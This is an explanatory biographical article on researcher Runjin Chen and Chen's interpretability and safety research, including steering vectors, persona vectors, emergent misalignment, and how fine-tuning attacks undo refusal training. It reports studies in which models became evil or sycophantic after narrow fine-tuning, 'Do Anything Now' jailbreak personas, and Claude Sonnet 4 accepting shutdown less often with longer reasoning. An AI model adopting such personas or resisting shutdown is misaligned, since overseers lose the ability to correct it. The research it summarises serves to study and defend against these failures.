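# Runjin Chen: doctoral research at UT Austin, the Anthropic Fellows program and interpretability work

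## Education, positions and what the public record shows

Runjin Chen is a machine learning researcher who works on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Much of Chen's recent work is in interpretability, the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. Chen studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began a PhD at the University of Texas at Austin in 2023 and moved into AI safety research in 2025 through a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. Chen's best-known work is a paper from that year on persona vectors. These are patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In April 2026 Chen was one of five core research contributors to *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew,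 Kauvar and colleagues (2026), an Anthropic study that looked for similar patterns tied to emotions inside Claude.

### Shanghai and Austin

The early dates come from a homepage that Chen wrote as a new doctoral student. Chen studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, earning a bachelor's degree in 2020 after four years and a master's in 2023. Chen won a National Scholarship in 2017, which went to the top 1% of the university's students, and an award for outstanding graduate students in March 2023. By 2019, while still an undergraduate, Chen had co-authored two papers on explaining neural networks. From February to June 2023, Chen was an algorithm engineering intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and worked on recommendation software, which picks what a user sees next.

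Chen joined VITA, Zhangyang "Atlas" Wang's machine learning research group at UT Austin, in August 2023 as one of three new PhD students. Wang is the adviser for the degree, which is in electrical and computer engineering. Chen listed two research interests at the time, large language models and graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links.

The VITA Group at UT Austin worked mainly on topics other than safety. Its web page lists machine learning, computer vision and "interdisciplinary data science" as the fields it publishes in, and its 2024 news includes papers on training language models with less memory, on 3D scenes and on chest X-rays. The group is also very productive, with ten papers accepted at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

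Wang has been away from the university for most of Chen's time there. According to UT Austin's *Atlas Wang* page, Wang has been on leave since May 2024 to work full-time as research director of XTX Markets in New York, leading work that combines algorithmic trading with deep learning. The leave began near the end of Chen's first year. Wang's group continued to announce papers and student awards through 2025 and into 2026.

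Chen's own output rose over the same period. The bibliographic database entry *Runjin Chen* lists 20 items from 2019 to 2025, 11 of them from 2025. One paper appears twice, as a preprint and in its published form, so the actual count is 19.

### The Anthropic Fellows program

A copy of the VITA group's news page lists Chen's selection as an "Anthropic AI Safety Fellow 2025" among the group's awards for that year. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, July 2025), on which Chen is third author, is firmer evidence of the fellowship. It lists Chen's affiliations as the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Texas at Austin, so Chen was still attached to the university that summer.

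Anthropic set up the Fellows program as a pilot, with a first cohort of 10 to 15 people working full-time on AI safety research for six months. Applications for that cohort closed on 20 January 2025. Anthropic planned to match fellows with mentors and projects in March and start them mid-month. Any later cohorts would start on a rolling basis. A fellow who started in mid-March could well have released a paper by July, so Chen was probably in the first cohort, though no dated source confirms it.

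Anthropic aimed the program at mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research, but it took applications from any career stage and did not require experience in the field. According to the fuller announcement, posted to a forum as *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, applicants needed strong Python skills and permission to work in the United States or Britain. Anthropic expected them to work from Berkeley or London, with case-by-case exceptions, and would judge them on technical excellence and research potential. People with other obligations, such as coursework, could apply if they could still spend 40 hours a week on the research, which allowed doctoral students to apply.

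Fellows were not Anthropic employees. They received a stipend of $2,100 a week and access to benefits, and they shared a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, human data and other costs. Anthropic researchers suggested possible projects, met the fellows weekly and answered questions on Slack between meetings. Ethan Perez and Joe Benton, whom the announcement listed as possible mentors, co-authored the July 2025 paper with Chen. Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish the program with a research paper as first or joint first author.

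All fellows' projects had to use open-source models or publicly available APIs, the paid services through which outside programmers send text to a model and get text back. An ordinary API does not expose the numbers computed inside the model, so a fellow who wanted to examine or change those numbers had to work on an open-source model rather than Claude.

In the announcement, Anthropic did not promise fellows a job afterwards, but it noted that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. In a 2026 call for applications, when the fellowship ran for four months, the company reported that it had had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined it full-time.

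### Current position

Chen seems to have made the same move, probably by April 2026. The July 2025 paper listed fellows under "Anthropic Fellows Program" and the company's own researchers under "Anthropic". The emotion concepts paper, published on 2 April 2026, lists all 16 authors, including Chen, under "Anthropic" alone. Chen is also named on an Anthropic paper from three months later, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Reading-group slides on that paper by Liang (2026) list Chen among 16 Anthropic researchers but not among the three core contributors.

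Chen has no published job title, and the two affiliations narrow the start date at Anthropic only to between July 2025 and April 2026. It is also unclear whether Chen has finished, paused or left the PhD.

Chen's homepage is out of date. It describes Chen as a "first-year" PhD student who expects to finish in 2028. It also lists LLaGA as a preprint, although VITA had announced the paper's acceptance at ICML by June 2024. The text must therefore have been written before then, during Chen's first academic year at Austin and at least nine months before the fellowship began. The 2028 date was a new student's estimate, so it is weak evidence of where the degree stands at the end of 2026.

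Chen's personal views on AI risk do not appear on the homepage, which has no essays or opinions, or on the university's or Anthropic's pages, which carry no interviews or talks by Chen. They may be recorded elsewhere. The joint papers are weak evidence of what Chen thinks. Sofroniew and colleagues, 16 people in all, agreed to publish the statement that emotion-like patterns in a model do not imply that it feels anything, but this does not reveal what any one of them thinks in private. For the fellowship, Anthropic looked for applicants "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", but Chen's selection does not show how large Chen takes those risks to be, or what Chen would do about them.

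### Activations, directions and steering

Most of Chen's work since 2025 rests on a small set of ideas about what happens inside a language model.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Between input and output, it works only with numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers called activations. Activations are temporary, and the model computes new ones for every token it processes. The model's weights are also numbers, but they are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model.

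The model does this in a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack, the list encodes little more than which token this is. By the top, the layers have added enough information from the context for the model to turn the list into a score for every possible next token.

A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of activations, and some directions represent recognisable concepts or traits. To find one, researchers commonly run the model on many texts that show a trait and on others that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

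Suppose, as a toy example, that a model's activation at some layer is just two numbers. These average (3, 1) on sycophantic replies and (1, 2) on frank ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the sycophancy vector. Multiplying each entry of a new activation by the matching entry of this vector and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. The sycophantic average scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and the frank average scores 0. A new prompt that produces the activation (1, 3) scores −1, so by this measure the model is not about to give a sycophantic reply.

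Steering means adding the vector to the activation, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In symbols, the activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.5, the activation (1, 3) becomes

(1, 3) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 2.5),

and its score rises from −1 to 1.5. The later layers carry on from the altered numbers exactly as if the earlier layers had produced them, and if the vector really captures sycophancy, the reply comes out more flattering. Subtracting the same amount gives (0, 3.5), with a score of −3.5, and pushes the other way. Real models have thousands of numbers where this one has two, and researchers must also choose at which layers and tokens to step in. They need a sensible scale for the push as well. Sofroniew and colleagues measure it against the average size of the activations at the layer in question, so a strength of 0.5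 is a push half as large as a typical activation.

When researchers measure a trait with a vector, a high score shows only that a pattern tends to appear alongside the trait, perhaps for an incidental reason. If the sycophantic texts in the toy case also happened to be longer, the vector would partly track length. Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar problem. Things unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the scores on their emotion vectors, and they used emotionally neutral text to filter some of that out. Steering, by contrast, is an experiment, so if adding the vector changes what the model does, the change in activations caused the change in behaviour, even if the vector also tracks other things.

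Fine-tuning also changes behaviour, by training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This alters the weights, so the effects last until somebody trains the model again. Steering doesn't change the weights, and its effects end when researchers stop adding the vector. Fine-tuning that changes a model's character can also shift its activations along a trait's direction, and researchers can measure that shift.

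## Research in Shanghai and Austin, 2019 to 2025

Chen started in interpretability, spent several years on graphs and databases, and returned to studying the internals of language models in 2025. That year's work includes SEAL, a method that uses steering to shorten a model's reasoning, and three papers on safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Chen was first or joint first author of six of the nine main papers from 2019 to 2025.

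### Explaining networks, then matching records

Chen wrote both 2019 papers with Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and both were published and presented as conference talks. Chen shared first authorship of the computer vision paper, *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, with Hao Chen. To find out what an image-recognition network bases each prediction on, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a second, simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions. This additive model computes a score as a sum of separate contributions, so a reader can see how much each one counted. Because the contributions can be wrong even when their total is right, the team added terms to the training objective that guide the model away from biased explanations.

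Chen was fourth of six authors on the language paper, which Guan and colleagues presented at ICML. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, measured how much information about each input word survives at a given layer. They add random noise to the numbers that represent each word and look for the largest amount that leaves the layer's activations almost unchanged. If a word tolerates a lot of noise, the layer has discarded most of its detail. In the sentence "It is very funny!", "It" tolerates a lot and "funny" very little. The search minimises

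−Σ log σᵢ + (1/Kλ) · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σₛ²

where σᵢ is the noise on word i, s is the layer's original activation and Φ(x̃) is its activation on the noisy sentence. The first term rewards noise and the second penalises any change in the activations. K is the number of values that represent a word, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and σₛ² puts the change on a common scale.

Guan and colleagues used the measure to compare four kinds of language network. BERT, which had already learned from a large body of text before its training on the task, classified the sentiment of sentences with 93% accuracy, against 82% to 85% for the others. In one example, BERT's early layers dropped words such as "to" and "it", and its last layers kept "charm" and "memorable". The LSTM, an older design, lost "memorable". These comparisons rest on a few example sentences and samples of 100 per dataset, so they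 illustrate but don't prove why BERT did better.

Chen turned to databases during the master's degree. Chen's homepage lists two first-author papers from that time, both with Yanyan Shen. GNEM (2021) is a method for entity matching, the task of working out which database records refer to the same real-world thing. It compares one record with a whole set of candidates at once. GCF-RD (2022) uses graphs to learn from relational databases, which hold data in linked tables, when only some of the examples have labels.

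### LLaGA: graphs as input for a language model

Chen's first paper as lead author at Austin, *LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), connected the earlier work on graphs to language models. Chen wrote it with Tong Zhao and Neil Shah of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, Ajay Jaiswal of UT Austin, and Zhangyang Wang, Chen's adviser. *LLaGA* deals with graphs whose nodes contain text, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Graph neural networks handled such data well, but they usually had to be trained for one task at a time. Language models could handle many tasks, but they take sequences as input, and a graph described in words becomes long and loses much of its structure.

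LLaGA first lays out the neighbourhood of a node in a fixed order. Suppose paper A has links to B, C and D. B also has a link to G, C has no others, and D has links to E and F. With room for three neighbours per node, the sequence is

A | B C D | A G – | A – – | A E F

where a dash is an empty slot. A reappears because it is itself a neighbour of B, C and D. Every slot always stands for the same position relative to the central node, so the order alone conveys the structure. In the experiments LLaGA sampled ten neighbours per node over two steps, which makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 slots. A second layout is shorter and covers more ground. It has one entry per distance from the central node, and computes each entry by averaging the neighbours' entries from the step before.

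An existing text encoder then turns each node's text into a vector. In the detailed layout, LLaGA attaches a code for the slot's position. A small network, the projector, then converts each vector into the form the language model uses for words, and the results go into the prompt where the graph belongs. Chen and colleagues trained only the projector and left the language model, the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna, unchanged. The training questions, drawn from three citation networks and one product network, asked for a node's category or description, or whether two nodes were linked.

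A single LLaGA projector, trained on all the datasets and tasks with the averaging layout, classified nodes with 75.0% to 94.5% accuracy, depending on the dataset. GPT-3.5, then a leading general model, scored 6 to 20 points lower. The best specialist networks, each trained on a single dataset and task, scored 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than LLaGA, whose advantage was that one projector could handle them all. After training only on the citation networks, LLaGA also predicted links between products in unseen data with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the better of two graph neural networks.

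The graph layout mattered more for predicting links than for classifying nodes. In a medical citation network, the model predicted links with 92.4% accuracy when Chen and colleagues gave it the detailed layout, and 78.2% when they gave it only the central node. Its accuracy at classifying nodes was only half a percentage point lower with the central node alone, so the node's own text was evidently enough for most of that task.

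### SEAL: steering a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often work through a problem at length before they answer, and much of that text can be repetitive. In *SEAL* (2025), Chen, Zhenyu Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to cut the repetition without retraining the model. Chen and Zhang, another of Wang's doctoral students, were equal first authors.

They cut the working at every blank line and call each piece a thought. Keywords then sort the thoughts into three types:

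- **Transition:** the model changes approach. The thought begins with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another method".
- **Reflection:** the model checks its work. The thought begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure" or "hold on".
- **Execution:** everything else, which is mostly step-by-step solving.

On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a small reasoning model produced more thoughts for problems it got wrong than for equally difficult ones it got right. Most of the extra thoughts were reflection and transition thoughts and the execution steps that followed them. This is only a correlation. Too much checking may cause errors, or a model may check more because its solution is already failing.

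Steering can help separate the two explanations. To find the steering vector, Chen and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 training problems and recorded its activations at the blank lines between thoughts. In the deeper layers, execution thoughts formed a cluster almost entirely separate from reflection and transition thoughts. The steering vector is the average activation for execution thoughts minus the average for reflection and transition thoughts.

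While the model works on a new problem, SEAL adds this vector, at a strength of 1, to the activation at the end of every thought. It does so at a single layer, the 20th in the two smaller models and the 55th in the largest. This steers the model toward solving and away from checking and switching. Chen's later work on persona vectors used the same kind of subtraction for character traits.

| Model | Math-500 | GSM8K (school maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
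|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0% → 78.0%; 4,526 → 3,154 tokens | 74.1% → 82.0%; 2,015 → 999 | 18.5% → 28.5%; 8,205 → 6,923 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8% → 89.4%; 3,389 → 2,661 | 88.0% → 88.4%; 1,142 → 811 | 44.5% → 51.7%; 6,856 → 5,974 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4% → 91.0%; 2,113 → 1,716 | 95.4% → 95.7%; 698 → 525 | 62.5% → 63.5%; 6,016 → 5,309 |

Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, and the answers became 12% to 50% shorter. The vector came only from mathematics problems but also helped with code, where it worked better for the two smaller models than a vector extracted from coding problems. The largest model gained the least, and its accuracy on the harder half of the difficulty scale in Math-500 fell from 86.6% to 85.5%.

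Much of the largest gain on Math-500, 11 points for the smallest model, probably came from breaking endless loops of rechecking. The models in these tests always chose the highest-scoring next token, which can cause such loops. Chen and colleagues repeated some of the tests with sampling, which chooses tokens partly at random and can also break the loops. With sampling, the smallest model scored 79.9% on Math-500 without steering, more than the 78.0% it had reached with SEAL in the original tests. Adding SEAL raised the score to 81.6%. More of the gain remained in coding, where the 7B model rose from 49.7% to 56.3%, and SEAL still shortened answers by 11% to 26% across the repeated tests.

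The direction of steering matters, since a vector that weakened execution cut the 7B model's Math-500 score from 85.8% to 65.0%. Suppressing as much reflection as possible did not give the best results, so some of the checking is useful. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely to be generated. This only partly worked, because the models' output still expressed some of the same doubts in other words. That suggests the vector acts on something more general than vocabulary.

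### How deep safety training goes

Models that refuse harmful requests can start answering them after a little further training, even on harmless data. The three safety papers study where in a model this refusal behavior is located, which training examples teach it best, and how to make it last. All three use requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate means a safer model.

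Chen led the first, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025), with seven co-authors. They examined how much of what a model learns in alignment training, which covers helpfulness and accuracy as well as safety, is only a change of style. They compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after that training. In the version without alignment training, they froze every layer and trained only the final matrix, which turns the last activations into scores for the next token, to match the aligned version's predictions as closely as possible. Anything the model gained this way required no change to how the layers below process text, and Chen and colleagues call this part of what alignment teaches "superficial".

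The adjustment matched full alignment on safety, cutting the smaller model's attack success rate from 66% to zero. It recovered less of the other improvements, on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one example, a question about the total cost of some pastries, the adjusted model copied the aligned model's orderly steps and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The aligned model got the correct total, $694.

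Superficial safety is also easy to restore. Fine-tuning on a small dataset built to shift the model's identity raised the aligned model's attack success rate from zero to 96%. Chen and colleagues then added a variant of the extracted adjustment that uses the model's token scores instead of its activations, and the rate fell to 8%. The model's score on a standard exam-style test of general knowledge dropped by only one point. However, the matrix was trained on questions from the same four collections as the tests, so the perfect safety score may not hold for very different attacks. The paper also does not establish what the deeper part of alignment consists of.

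Yifan Wang of Purdue University led the second paper, with Chen second of ten authors. It concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that shows a model pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

−log sigmoid( β [ log(p/p₀) for the chosen answer − log(p/p₀) for the rejected one ] )

where p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and β is a scale. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two answers counts, so anything that reliably tells them apart will lower the loss, whether or not it has to do with safety.

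Developers often take the chosen answers from a stronger model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes models safer, using 10,000 prompts and six models of seven to eight billion parameters. After training, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 56% when GPT-4o supplied the chosen answers and Llama supplied the rejected ones. The rate was 16% when Llama wrote both and a separate scoring model picked the best and worst. Self-written answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and scores on general tests hardly changed.

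The comparison with GPT-4o is not entirely fair, because it changes both who writes the answers and how the pairs are selected. Wang and colleagues also drew answers from a pool of 11 models and used a scoring model to select the pairs. In that comparison, the advantage of self-written answers shrank to between 2 and 15 points. With 100 test prompts per model, the smallest gaps are only two or three prompts. The result also depends on the measure. The main figures use GPT-4o's judgments of harmfulness, but on a cruder check for refusal phrases, the mixed pool did as well as or better than self-written answers for every model. There is therefore much better evidence against using a stronger model's answers directly than against mixing answers from several models.

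Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise the author's style and little about harm. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. They ran three further tests to find the stylistic cue but did not identify one. These tests used pairs in which people had picked the chosen answer and the model had written the rejected one. The attack success rate was 51% on the original pairs, 49% after matching the answers for length, 60% after cleaning up the formatting and 53% after matching for relevance.

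The third paper, LoX, tries to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. Gabriel Perin of the University of São Paulo led it, and Chen was second of six authors. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from the change that alignment makes to a model's weights, ΔW, which is the aligned weights minus the original ones. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this change into components ranked by size. In their main test model, a version of Llama 2 that they had aligned themselves, the top six components of each weight matrix were enough to reproduce its safety. LoX adds those components a second time, enlarged:

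new weights = original weights + ΔW + α · (top components of ΔW)

With α = 1.25, the top components are 2.25 times their usual strength, so any later fine-tuning has more to undo. The method needs no training, only copies of the model from before and after alignment.

Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on five datasets. After training on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions, the attack success rate was 7% with LoX and 52% without. After training on 100 deliberately harmful examples, it was 9% with LoX and 63% without. The model could still learn new skills, and its accuracy after training on school mathematics fell by only 0.6 points.

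LoX made the identity-shifting attack more effective on a version of Llama 2 with about a third as much safety training, raising the attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. On Mistral, it cut the rate by only three percentage points after fine-tuning on a second harmless instruction set. One Mistral version produced nonsense at the usual strength, so Perin and colleagues reduced α to 0.5. LoX also gave no protection when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics at the highest learning rate they tried. An older defence, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, did better on three of the five datasets, but it works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning.

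LoX and Chen's paper on superficial knowledge together help explain why training on a few examples can undo safety training. In Llama 2, a change to the output matrix or to a few components of each matrix accounts for most of the refusals on AdvBench, so later training needs to overwrite little to remove them.

### Collaborators and other papers

Junyuan Hong, who was a postdoctoral researcher in the VITA group in 2024, co-authored SEAL and all three safety papers. Zhangyang Wang co-authored LLaGA, SEAL, *More is Less* and LoX, though not the paper on superficial knowledge. Perin, Nina Hirata of the University of São Paulo and Xuxi Chen of UT Austin worked on both that paper and LoX. SEAL, *More is Less* and LoX came out between April and June 2025, when the Anthropic fellowship had probably begun, but all three give UT Austin as Chen's only affiliation. VITA later announced their acceptance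 at COLM, a conference on language models. The database entry *Runjin Chen* also lists co-authored papers on long contexts, efficient inference, recommendation systems and 3D vision, and one from October 2025 titled *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*

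## Projects in the Anthropic Fellows program

Chen has three known projects from the fellowship, all from 2025. Two of them, mentored by Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, are about the characters or "personas" that a language model can take on. The third was a larger collaboration on what happens when models reason for longer.

### A search for misaligned personas

The first project, in May 2025, was an attempt to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in many other ways. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to get money. Its list began with robbing a bank.

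*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), listed under Chen's name on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models that anyone can download. The team first trained a sparse autoencoder for each model, which breaks the model's activations down into features from a dictionary of 131,072. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many have a meaning that people can recognise.

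The team then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, which made them misaligned on questions unrelated to medicine. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, averaged each version's activations just before the reply, and subtracted one average from the other. They treated the 200 features closest in direction to that difference as possible causes of the misalignment. To narrow these down, they had Claude describe each feature from the texts that activated it most. They also steered the original model with each feature while it answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet.

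They picked out ten features per model. One of Llama's features was most active on "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil alter ego, and steering with it produced plans to destroy the world. Qwen's ten included features for sarcasm, fictional villains and cruelty. Switching off the ten features at a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer but did not eliminate them.

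The same features also grew stronger, though by less, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. The team guessed, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features so heavily that any further training slightly weakens the suppression. The selection of features also depended somewhat on chance. When the team repeated the fine-tuning three times, all ten Llama features made the top 200 every time, but only five of Qwen's ten did.

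The team stopped when they learned that Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had done similar work. Wang's group had searched GPT-4o with a much larger dictionary and found a "misaligned persona" feature. Adding it produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced them. Their full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also covers reasoning models and models without safety training. The fellows' version added a partial replication on small public models and autoencoders that other researchers could use.

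Later work suggests that training does not simply switch a bad persona on and off. OpenAI had used only 120 examples of secure code to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Owain Evans, who worked with Chen on persona vectors, later tested corrective fine-tuning and two other remedies. According to a podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when prompts resembled the original training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some features become weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening certain ones can re-align them.

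### Longer reasoning, worse answers

Reasoning models generally do better when they reason for longer. For their July 2025 paper on inverse scaling, Aryo Pradipta Gema of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues looked for tasks where models do worse the longer they reason. Gema led the project and did most of the work. Chen, one of 14 authors, ran some of the experiments on open-weight models and helped with the writing.

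The team had to build most of these tasks because accuracy held up on standard arithmetic tests. They compared nine models in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the other, they gave no instruction about length, sampled five answers to each question and sorted them from shortest to longest.

The simplest task begins with a line such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, and to about 80% when the distraction was code. With five distractors, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest.

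OpenAI's o3 resisted distractions better but had trouble with familiar framings. One question opens like the birthday paradox, a probability puzzle about people in a room, and then asks only how many rooms there are. On questions like this, o3 often used the original puzzle's complicated solution. It did better when the team added more distractions, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the original puzzle.

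Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model 8 or 16 real students with their grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles that require tracking many clues, the longest answers from Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate than the shortest. When the team set the amount of reasoning instead of leaving it to the models, the results were mixed.

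Sorting answers by length shows only a correlation, as do the counts of thoughts in SEAL. Asking for more reasoning is a better test of cause. Opus 4's decline on the counting task appeared with both methods, but R1's steep fall appeared only when answers were sorted by length.

The team also ran 15 sets of safety questions. On one set, about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. The longer answers often expressed reluctance, followed by doubt about whether it was real. Gema and colleagues singled out this set because its trend was clear. Results on most of the other sets were flat or noisy, so this is weak evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

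The percentages describe systems from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced all nine. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the effect again using the same sorting method on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two, but with distractors they were worse on all four for every model tested. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that is only wasteful from extra reasoning that makes answers worse, and argues that making models more efficient does not fix the latter.

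### Persona vectors

Chen and Andy Arditi, another fellow, led the persona vectors project under Lindsey's supervision, with Henry Sleight and Owain Evans. Arditi and Sleight had also worked on the inverse scaling paper. Arditi was already known for a 2024 paper on how a single direction in activation space influences whether a model refuses a request.

The May project had started from a misaligned model and searched for whatever had changed inside it. Persona vectors start from a trait that somebody names. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), published on 1 August, describes an automated process:

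1. A researcher enters a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it in ordinary language.
2. The software generates prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, such as evil and non-evil replies.
3. It compares the model's activations on the two kinds of reply. The difference is the persona vector.
4. The researchers steer the model with the vector to check that the trait appears.

The team concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Steering with the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. A model might also develop one of these traits without steering.

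One use of the vectors is monitoring. The team wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They paired these with various questions and measured how active the trait's vector was. The evil vector tended to be active when the model was about to give an evil reply. Because the signal comes before the reply, a developer could in principle step in before the user sees it. But a trait is easier to detect when instructions are written to bring it out than when a model drifts slowly in an ordinary conversation, and Anthropic's article gives no error rates.

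### Preventative steering

The team also built datasets that gave models bad traits during fine-tuning, though some of the material looked fairly harmless. For example, a model trained on wrong answers to maths questions became evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination.

They first tried subtracting the persona vector while the trained model was running. This reversed the change in character but also made the model less capable. They then tried preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Training on evil replies normally pushes the model to become more evil because that helps it fit the data. If the vector already supplies that shift, fitting the data requires less of it in the weights.

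In the invented two-number example from earlier, the sycophancy vector is (2, −1). Suppose developers fine-tune a frank model, at (1, 2) with a score of 0, on sycophantic replies, and the model can fit those replies only by moving to their average, (3, 1).

| Vector added during training | Activation at the start | Change that training makes | Activation once the vector is gone | Sycophancy score |
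|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 |
| 1 × vector | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 × vector | (5, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 3) | −5 |

With the vector at single strength, training has nothing to change, so the model stays as frank as before. At double strength, the vector overshoots, so training compensates and leaves the model less sycophantic than before.

Something like the overshoot does occur in real training, although real training can fit the data in many other ways. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on evil replies. The model scored about 92 out of 100 for evil without protection and about 33 with preventative steering at a strength of 2. The activations of the model trained with steering ended up further from the evil direction than the original model's. A random vector of the same size gave almost no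 protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

These experiments support only part of Anthropic's explanation. If the vector simply supplied what the model needed to fit the data, the model should predict the evil text better with the vector added. It did at strengths up to 1, but at 2 its predictions were worse than with no vector. Yet the protection was stronger at 2, and at 9 the evil score fell to about 3. At those strengths, training seems to counteract the vector, as in the last row of the table. This does not fully explain the protection, which weakened but did not disappear when Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal along the evil direction.

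Anthropic reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss of capability on MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge. Chen and Arditi tried a harder case in a September 2025 post, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more willing to state things it does not know, and they wanted to prevent that without losing the facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering after training brought hallucination back to its original level but cut that accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering also kept hallucination at its original level, with accuracy at 79%. On clean data, it hardly changed MMLU scores.

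MMLU can miss other side effects. Grant and colleagues also trained a model on evil replies written entirely in capital letters, to test whether it could learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. Preventative steering at a strength of 2 reduced the share of its later text in capitals to 51%, from 99% without protection.

Preventative steering also changes how often models refuse harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested three models and found that MMLU scores moved by a few points at most. With the hallucination vector, however, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72% to 4% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may mostly have undone that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the rate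 on Llama rose from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes are especially uncertain.

Preventative steering was also much less effective against hallucination in these later tests. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, all three models still showed the trait at 70% or more at the highest steering strength. In Grant and colleagues' main model, hallucination fell only from 99 to 86. Chen and Arditi had taught their model true facts rather than fabrications, and had steered at every layer, whereas both later teams steered at one. Either difference could explain the weaker results.

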